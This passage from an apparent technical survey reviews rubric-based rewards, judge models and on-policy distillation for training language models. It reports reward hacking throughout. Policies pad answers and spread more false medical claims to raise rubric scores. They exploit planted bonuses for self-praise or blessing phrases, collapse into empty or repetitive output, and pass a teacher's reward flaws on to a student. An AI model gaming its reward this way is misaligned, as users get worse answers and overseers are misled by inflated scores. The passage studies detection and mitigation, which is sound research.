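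The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, on answers by older GPT-4 models. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 against the experts on a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts as well as the panel's members did, some of the new credit it gave and the panel refused may have been deserved. The result for GPT-4o-mini is firmer, because it agreed with the experts less than the panel's members did.

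### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly will still miss faults the rubric doesn't cover, like the false claim about antibiotics in the burn example. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The panel made one comparison using the rubric and another without it, in which it rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several general qualities.

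On 432 prompts, a majority of the judge models picked a winner both with the rubric and without it. The trained policy won 373 of these (86%) when the judges used the rubric, but the original model won 355 (82%) when they didn't. The paper's text gives these shares as 85.8% and 78.4%.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
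| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

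Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. When a prompt's answers satisfied more of the "contains" criteria, they also tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was practically unrelated to the number of criteria satisfied. The policy could therefore give patients more wrong information without becoming less accurate per claim.

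The rubric-free test was not neutral about length, because its instructions told the models to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some patients would accept more padding for a more complete answer, but neither patients nor physicians compared these answers in the study. Without a rubric, the models preferred the original on HealthBench prompts only 57% of the time. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, and verdicts with and without them agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the training rubrics.

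A stronger training judge helped here too. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and by 0.31 and 1.65 in science. But when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, it did not prefer any trained policy's answers overall to the original model's.

### Planting a known bias

In all these measurements, true quality is an estimate by other models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made part of the problem observable by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second looks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

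$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately. The clean judge may have biases of its own, but they know exactly what the bonus rewards.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a set format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each feature on both an instruction-following dataset and HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which the bonus and the rewarded habit were both clearly established.

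| Task and planted bias | Association with success | Onset step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

The second column is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of finding the habit in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the habit was more common in successful answers. In both datasets, the policy discovered a bias sooner when the habit was associated with good answers. Legitimate rewards then made the habit more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. With three runs per dataset, the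 pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier findings on length, where padding grew out of a feature that often accompanied quality.

Habits that were harder to produce spread more slowly after their discovery. Most habits became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly, and the original model produced it only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other habits.

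Two of the six runs would have looked free of hacking if they had ended at step 400, so a short run without visible hacking doesn't prove that the same reward won't be hacked in a longer one.

Hacking also made the policies less capable. Ordinary training on HealthBench raised the score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The decline did not always show in ArenaHard scores. The policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction data scored 10.5 on ArenaHard, slightly above the original model's 10.3, although its score on a test of following instructions had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

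Wang and colleagues then built a language model agent to search training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it began. The best version's estimates differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time detected nothing in three of the six runs.

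This is a good result on a fairly easy test. Each run had one planted habit that a reader could name once they spotted it, while a real judge has many biases that overlap with good writing. The comparison also covered only runs with hacking, so it does not measure how often the detector would flag a healthy run.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria when computing the reward for each prompt at each step. It scored all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly. The judge still graded the full rubric, so the method required no extra judge calls.

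The team, mostly from Scale AI, trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive model, graded the policies on separate medical and science benchmarks. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter policies' best scores from Sonnet, followed by their average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
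|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak, at about step 200, would have kept the score at 67.5%, ten points above the best dropout policy's average late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when checking for the peak is impractical, and even then it only reduces how far the score falls when training runs too long.

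The method's mathematics partly explains this limit. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, leaving out each criterion with the same probability makes the push on each answer noisier but does not change its average direction. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This may slow the learning of narrow tricks, but an answer that the judge overrates still gains on average.

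The medical gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. The team ran one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the policy without dropout, so only one run showed a gain. Almost every other result comes from a single run, though the science gains of 6 to 7 points are larger than the 3-point difference between those two runs.

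Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the requirement usually keeps its influence. Removing them as a pair raises the chance of losing both to 50%. The paper reports further gains at every size, but the repeated medical setting again gives reason for caution. The 2.8-point gain reported for that setting compares the later run of each method, and in the earlier runs the grouped version did 1.1 points worse.

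### Letting programs check what they can

Another approach leaves the judge model fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need judgement. The Huawei team applied the method, called RLR³, to questions about images. If an answer should give the time on a clock, a language model copies the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy that by mistake. A judge model scores the remaining criteria without access to the image, because otherwise it might work out the answer itself and credit it to the policy.

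The reward also separates essential criteria from additional ones. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the rest.

To measure how easily a policy could cheat this reward, the team prepared 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and counted how often they received undeserved credit.

| Kind of bad answer | With program checks | Judge model alone |
|---|---|---|
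| Reasoning but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The two systems were about equally accurate on normal answers, at 95.0% and 95.3%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no benefit from the checks. The checks did reduce false credit, but only modestly. On answers written to fool the judge, the criteria with program checks had a false credit rate of 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for the other criteria. The program compares values exactly, but a language model has to find the value first, and an attacker can mislead the model at that step.

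Averaged over 15 benchmarks, policies trained with RLR³ for up to 1,000 steps scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for their final answers. This supports using detailed criteria in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the program checks, because the alternative had no rubric. Most of the benchmarks have definite answers, so the measured gains are more trustworthy than a judge model's preferences, but the tasks also suited the method. Programs could check 61% of the criteria in the data for the reward model, and they would be able to check far fewer for advice or fiction.

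### Cheap judges and random errors

The experiments with weak and strong judges suggest that developers should pay for a strong one, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a cheaper one is often sufficient. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company Handshake AI, used twelve judge models to train Qwen3 policies with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the trained policies.

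Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks as a judge. Opus, which the team used only for evaluation, cost $133. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge for each setting. The team chose Gemma as its example after seeing these results, so a developer with a new task could not be sure of picking an equally good judge.

Simple arithmetic explains why a judge that is often wrong can still be useful. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability $p$ and rejects a right one with probability $q$, and the errors depend on nothing else about the answer. Right answers then earn $1-q$ on average and wrong ones earn $p$, so the difference is

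$$(1-q)-p=1-p-q.$$

As long as $p+q$ is below 1, right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often.

Such errors do slow learning. If the policy solves a quarter of its problems and the judge is perfect, GRPO's advantages for right and wrong answers differ by about 2.3. With $p$ and $q$ both at 20%, the average difference is about 1.3. More answers or more steps can make up for this smaller difference. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, which added random errors to the rewards from coding tests. With error rates of up to 20%, the results stayed within about a point of those from clean rewards.

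The argument that random errors are safe on average fails if the errors depend on something the policy can control. Suppose the judge's error rates $p$ and $q$ are both 10%, except that one stock phrase always earns credit. If the phrase appears in one answer in a thousand before training, the judge's measured error rate hardly changes. But a policy that always uses the phrase earns 1.0, while one that is always right without using it averages 0.9. To prevent this, wrong answers must earn less than right ones for every kind of answer the policy can learn to write.

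Plesner and colleagues tested real judge models, which can make both kinds of error. The published accuracy, precision and recall of these judges make it possible to estimate $p$ and $q$ for individual criteria. The last column below gives the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on hard HealthBench prompts, where it scored 16% before training.

| Training judge | $p$ | $q$ | $1-p-q$ | Policy's score |
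|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17% | 13% | 0.70 | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20% | 22% | 0.58 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28% | 17% | 0.55 | 8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 44% | 23% | 0.33 | 29% |
| LFM2 24B | 59% | 33% | 0.08 | 21% |

If all the errors were random, the last two columns should rise and fall together. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same error rates, but the policy's score doubled under Gemma 4 26B and halved under Qwen3 8B. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the collapse under Qwen3 8B, so it isn't proof of reward hacking, but it does show that error rates measured on a fixed set of answers can fail to predict the results of training. LFM2's verdicts carried almost no information, yet the largest policy still improved under it. The smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 8% to 3% under LFM2, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one, much like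 the empty answers Zhao and colleagues had found.

The study did not test specifically for reward hacking, and it measured the judges' errors on answers from before training, when a policy has not yet learned what the judges overrate. Its runs were also short, at about 100 steps for HealthBench and 50 for PRBench. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar learning rate and a similar number of prompts per step. In their medical runs, the weak judge lowered the HealthBench score by only about 1 point at step 100 but by nearly 4 points at step 450. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a cheap judge may well be good enough for a short run but become worse value as training continues.

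PRBench answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of every run at least 35% of them were cut off. Plesner and colleagues can't say how much of the extra text was useful. The graders were again language models, which may share the training judges' bias toward long answers.

The only human check of the graders was by two reviewers, who found no mistakes in 50 of Opus's verdicts on HealthBench criteria. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 6%, and the check doesn't show whether people would find the trained policies more helpful. The main results of this study and of the two from Scale AI depend on models to judge whether the answers improved. Motwani and colleagues had annotators compare stories, which tests people's preferences directly.

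## 2025–2026: other uses of human-written answers, and DeepSeek's later recipe

With a rubric, the reward still depends on how a judge model scores each new answer. A human-written answer provides a fixed reference for comparison. When DeepSeek trained R1 on writing and advice, it used example answers only as text to imitate. Since 2025, several teams have instead used such answers to compute rewards. The policy generates its own reasoning, and the reward is based on whether that reasoning succeeds when checked against the existing answer.

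### The probability of a reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The training program then puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would have gone, and computes how likely the policy was to write it:

$$R=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}).$$

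Reasoning earns a higher reward when it makes the reference answer more probable under the policy. Computing that probability takes one pass of the policy over the reference answer, without a judge model.

The answer to the competition problem from the first section is 12. If the policy would write "12" 60% of the time after a certain line of reasoning, a rule-based reward would be 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree's reward would be 0.6 every time. The average is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are never noisier than the rule-based ones and are usually less noisy. The two rewards are equivalent on average only if exactly one string counts as correct.

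Each update also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its reasoning, as SFT would, but multiplies this part by $R$. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain and the reference answer is 6, $R$ is small, so the policy learns little from a correct answer that contradicts its reasoning.

The team trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a reward from a separate verifier model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

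| Policy size | Before training | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

These runs lasted 3,000 to 4,000 steps, up to ten times as many as in R1's preference training, though each step used only 128 answers. Persuasive writing cannot raise this reward, because the policy doesn't choose the text whose probability sets the reward. But Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

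One reason for keeping answers short is that a single unexpected word can ruin the product. If the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.006. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the reward by five, though the policy still hardly expected that word. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore use the average:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}).$$

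In the example, the reward changes only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Under GRPO the subtraction alone would cancel out, so any effect must come from the cut-off, which gives zero reward to all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than it is with no reasoning. RLPR drops questions whose rewards hardly vary, which removes many of the near-ties that GRPO would magnify.

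Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, all with definite answers, rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with rule-based rewards gave 52.6%, training with a verifier model gave 52.0%, and the team's own reproduction of VeriFree gave 49.4%.

### Long answers

A proof or an essay has hundreds of tokens, so its exact wording is always unlikely. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards on written proofs. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-112}$. Reasoning that made the proof a million times more likely would still earn almost no reward.

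Open-ended requests also have many good answers. Suppose the reference for the tentacle request is the poem about divers, and the policy plans an equally good one about a lighthouse keeper. Its plan makes the diver poem less likely, so the reward falls, as it would for a worse poem. Averaging over tokens probably helps little, because the policy predicts each word of the reference poem from the words before it, and can often get the next word right whatever it had planned.

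Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward avoids vanishingly small numbers, because a millionfold improvement adds about 13.8 however small the starting probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mostly from Meta, compared this log-probability reward with the other rewards. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability.

| Training on proofs, Llama model | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
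|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability reward, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability, similar to RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability reward | 3.04 | 9 |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. With the log-probability reward it matched SFT, but its reasoning shrank to nine tokens, mostly formatting. The update for this reward contains an SFT term at full weight as well as the term that trains the reasoning, so once the model stops reasoning, training amounts to SFT.

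The team traced the start of this collapse to the untrained model, which already gave the reference answer a higher probability when its reasoning was shorter. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. The team also tried first training the model to write proofs after a stretch of reasoning, which kept the length stable but again only equalled SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a related reward beat SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training.

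Perplexity favours imitation because it measures how well the model predicts the reference text. It would not capture the improvement if a policy learned to write sounder proofs in different words, and nobody graded the proofs themselves. The experiment therefore rules out an easy gain over SFT in predicting reference answers, but it does not show whether reasoning improved anything a reader would value.

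### A critic that looks for the expert

A reward can also come from the difference between an expert's answers and the policy's. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents a version called RARO. For each question, a critic receives the expert's answer and one from the policy, both unlabelled. It reasons about them, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

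| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ | $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ |

Because the critic can declare a tie, it doesn't have to guess when the answers are equally good. With $\tau_{\text{crit}}=0.55$, one of the values the team tested, the critic's best choice is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. One network plays both roles, and reinforcement learning trains both at once.

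Cai and colleagues tried RARO on a number puzzle, mathematics and poetry. The puzzle asks the model to combine four integers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with a rule-based reward. The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and poetry were as follows.

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Poems, win rate against the expert's |
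|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the reference answer's probability | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based reward | 66.2% | not possible |

RARO thus recovered a little over half of the gain from a rule-based reward in mathematics. Its critic also learned something about correctness. When it chose among 16 of the smallest model's solutions in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. For poetry, RARO did much better than the reference-probability reward, which fits the argument about the lighthouse keeper. But GPT-5 was the only judge of the poems, and it still preferred the expert's poem in three out of every four comparisons, or fewer if some were ties.

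The policy earns reward when the critic can't tell its answers from the expert's, and this doesn't require writing well. Suppose the expert poems seldom rhyme and the policy's first poems always do. The critic can recognize the policy's poems by their rhymes, so the policy can gain reward by dropping the rhymes, even if its images stay dull. The critic then has to find another difference. This is an advantage over a fixed reward model, which would keep rewarding the same trick. However, the critic will use any difference that identifies the author, even one that no reader cares about. Even a poem better than the expert's would lose reward if the critic could tell them apart.

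A critic trained only on recent answers might also stop detecting an old trick, which the policy could then use again. RARO stores all earlier answers and mixes some into the critic's training. Removing this store cut the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop among the five components that Cai and colleagues removed one at a time. The drop is consistent with the policy reusing old tricks, although ordinary instability could also cause it.

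Cai and colleagues derive RARO as a way to make the expert's answers as likely as possible after the policy has reasoned. SFT has the same aim without the reasoning, so RARO, like SFT, doesn't reward the policy for writing better than the expert. The team kept the checkpoint from each run that did best on validation data, so the scores don't show what happens to a policy that trains against the critic for too long.

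### What imitation and reinforcement learning damage

Cai and colleagues' mathematics results bear on a wider dispute about what SFT and reinforcement learning teach a model. Their paper cites *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, for the claim that imitation does not encourage the reasoning that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces. Their own results are consistent with that claim, since SFT on bare solutions left the 7-billion-parameter model no better at mathematics, while a rule-based reward added 22 points.

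Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rule-based rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of short-answer mathematics problems from 14.0% to 38.3%, but also raised the perplexity of the correct answers from 13.1 to 34.9. The model was right more often, but it was also more confident when it was wrong. SFT lowered perplexity to 2.1 and accuracy to 11.5%. The accuracy figures exaggerate how much SFT reduces accuracy, because the SFT model had to answer without reasoning.

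Reinforcement learning also depends on the model already producing the rewarded output often enough. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while one that started at 0.5% never learned. When SFT on the quotation came first, reinforcement learning succeeded quickly, which supports the usual practice of doing SFT before reinforcement learning.

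It is unclear how far these results carry over to writing and advice. Clay and colleagues also found that a graded reward for near misses can teach behaviour a model almost never produces, provided the reward is correct. A learned reward for poems is graded, so the model is unlikely to lack a training signal, but that signal may be wrong. The loss of calibration would matter for advice, where a user needs to know how sure the model is. None of these experiments measured calibration on advice, and simply counting right answers could not measure it.

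### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek (2026) describes its later recipe in *DeepSeek-V4*, a report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. After the text-prediction stage, their training largely follows that of the preceding model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with one major change at the end.

DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, software tool use and instruction following. It trains each specialist with SFT on examples from its area, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. The reward comes from rules and test cases where possible.

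For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek now prepares training data with rubrics and has a generative reward model assess the answers. This replaces reward models that output a single learned number. The policy is also the generative reward model, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2, and DeepSeek trains its judging and writing together by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM gave written judgements a year earlier but was tested mainly as a judge, whereas V4 uses such judgements to train a flagship model.

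According to DeepSeek, the new judge scores robustly and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The account of the pipeline gives no figures for either claim, including the number of annotations, and omits who wrote the rubrics and what reward the judge receives for judging a poem well. Those details matter because a policy that judges its own work may favour its own habits. RARO's critic also shares a network with the policy, but it is always given an expert's answer.

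DeepSeek also doesn't mention a step limit like the 400 steps in R1's preference training. It says only that it kept the GRPO settings for V4's specialists close to those of its earlier research, which may or may not include a short schedule for subjective tasks. The omission isn't evidence that generative rewards have made long training safe.

V4 changed how DeepSeek combines the skills at the end of training. V3.2 used mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model trains on several kinds of task, each with its own reward, as R1 did at the end of its training. V4 replaces that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which more than ten specialists serve as teachers for one student.

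### On-policy distillation, step by step

The student begins by writing its own answer to a prompt. The relevant teacher then reads that answer and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token. The update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats. For teachers $\pi_{E_1},\dots,\pi_{E_N}$ with weights $w_i$, training minimizes

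$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}).$$

Suppose the student, partway through the diver poem, gives "gold" a probability of 0.6 and "pearls" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at this position is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8}\approx 0.38.$$

It falls to zero when the student also uses 0.2 and 0.8, so training then stops making "pearls" likelier. With a reward model that scored "pearls" slightly higher, training would keep pushing its probability up.

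The student could also learn to copy the teacher through SFT on the teacher's answers. But it would practise only on the teacher's text and might not learn to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's guidance applies to what the student itself writes. Earlier projects usually compared the two models' probabilities only for the token the student had chosen. DeepSeek compares them for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because it found the single-token estimate, which takes less compute, noisy and often unstable.

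This stage uses no reward model or judge, so the student cannot exploit one directly. Using separate specialist teachers should also limit the kind of damage shown in DeepSeek's chart of R1-era training, where a coding score fell while the helpfulness reward rose. If preference training makes a conversational teacher worse at coding, the student can still learn coding from another teacher.

### How a teacher's reward hacking can reach the student

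The preference score has already shaped the specialists, and its errors can travel through them. The formulas from the section on overoptimization make this precise. Suppose a teacher has reached the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Its probability for an answer is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Putting this into the distillation loss gives

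$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_E)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ does not depend on the student. Minimizing the left side is the same as maximizing the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The student therefore pursues the teacher's old objective, with every flaw in the reward, although it never meets the reward model.

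Training for real teachers stops well short of this ideal, so the student learns the habits they have at that point. If an advice specialist uses bullet points in 90% of its answers because its judge scored them higher, the loss is lowest when the student uses them in 90% of its own. Distillation neither pushes the habit to 100% nor removes it. This is an inference from the loss function. A direct test would measure how often a teacher uses a known exploit, then how often its student does.

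The student can also exploit the teacher itself, as Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found in mathematics. They treat the teacher as an implicit reward model. For a token $y_t$ after the text $h_t$, the signal is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid h_t),$$

which is positive when the teacher $\pi_T$ finds the token likelier than the student $\pi_S$ does. They trained two students, one with a teacher derived from the same starting model and one with a less closely matched teacher.

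| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Matched student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Other student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Other student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Other student's teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The second student learned to write very long, repetitive answers, although its teacher almost never wrote them. Before training, this teacher already gave its best scores to the student's longest and most repetitive attempts, probably because once text starts to repeat itself, each further repetition is easy to predict and so gets a high probability. The training loss fell smoothly in both runs, so the problem didn't show up there.

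A model that writes well may therefore be poor at judging text unlike its own, a weakness ordinary reward models share. Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse either by ignoring answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about 3 points, or by giving the student some SFT first. They used the estimate of the loss that takes less compute. DeepSeek's estimate is less noisy but has the same average gradient, so it would not by itself correct a teacher's bias.

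In the successful setting, distillation made the student's existing abilities easier to use, but the team found no new ones. Before distillation, the student could solve 73 contest problems if it had enough attempts. After distillation, the student trained with one teacher solved 65 of these and the student trained with the other solved 63. Both needed far fewer attempts, but neither solved any problem outside the original 73.

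### Tasks outside the distillation data

A student model that matches its teachers on the training tasks may still have lost skills elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on sets of mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning to train some as specialist teachers, and distillation to train others from those teachers. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data. On harder contests, both teachers and students did worse than the model they all started from.

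| Training | Average loss on harder contests, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one dataset | 11.4 |
| Distillation from one of those teachers | 8.6 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning on several datasets | 15.7 |
| Distillation from several teachers | 11.2 |
| Distillation from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model | 3.0 |

Distillation from several teachers lost about 29% less than mixed reinforcement learning, which supports DeepSeek's choice between similar methods for V4. In the last row, the larger teacher was better than the starting model on most of these tests, but its student still got worse, so the students' losses did not simply come from their teachers.

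The sizes of the losses should be treated with some caution. The team counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if every specialist teacher kept at least 97% of the starting model's score on it. The "harder" group therefore consists of tests on which at least one teacher had already fallen below that threshold, which makes losses there more likely. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by defining difficulty in advance as the number of operations a problem requires. Its student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems as long as those it had trained on, but only 76–86% on longer ones.

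Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that require two skills at once. A student that learned to code from one teacher and to read long documents from another improved at both. But on questions about large bodies of code, which require both skills, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher. Across three pairings of skills, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on the combined task.

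Better teachers combined with broader training data removed the losses in these experiments. DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers covering many areas, so its losses may be smaller than those of a student trained on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics, coding, tool use and long documents, where a program or an answer key can show that a skill has declined. To run an equivalent test for advice, researchers might train a student on one teacher's medical knowledge and another's way of speaking to frightened patients, then ask doctors and patients whether its answers had both.
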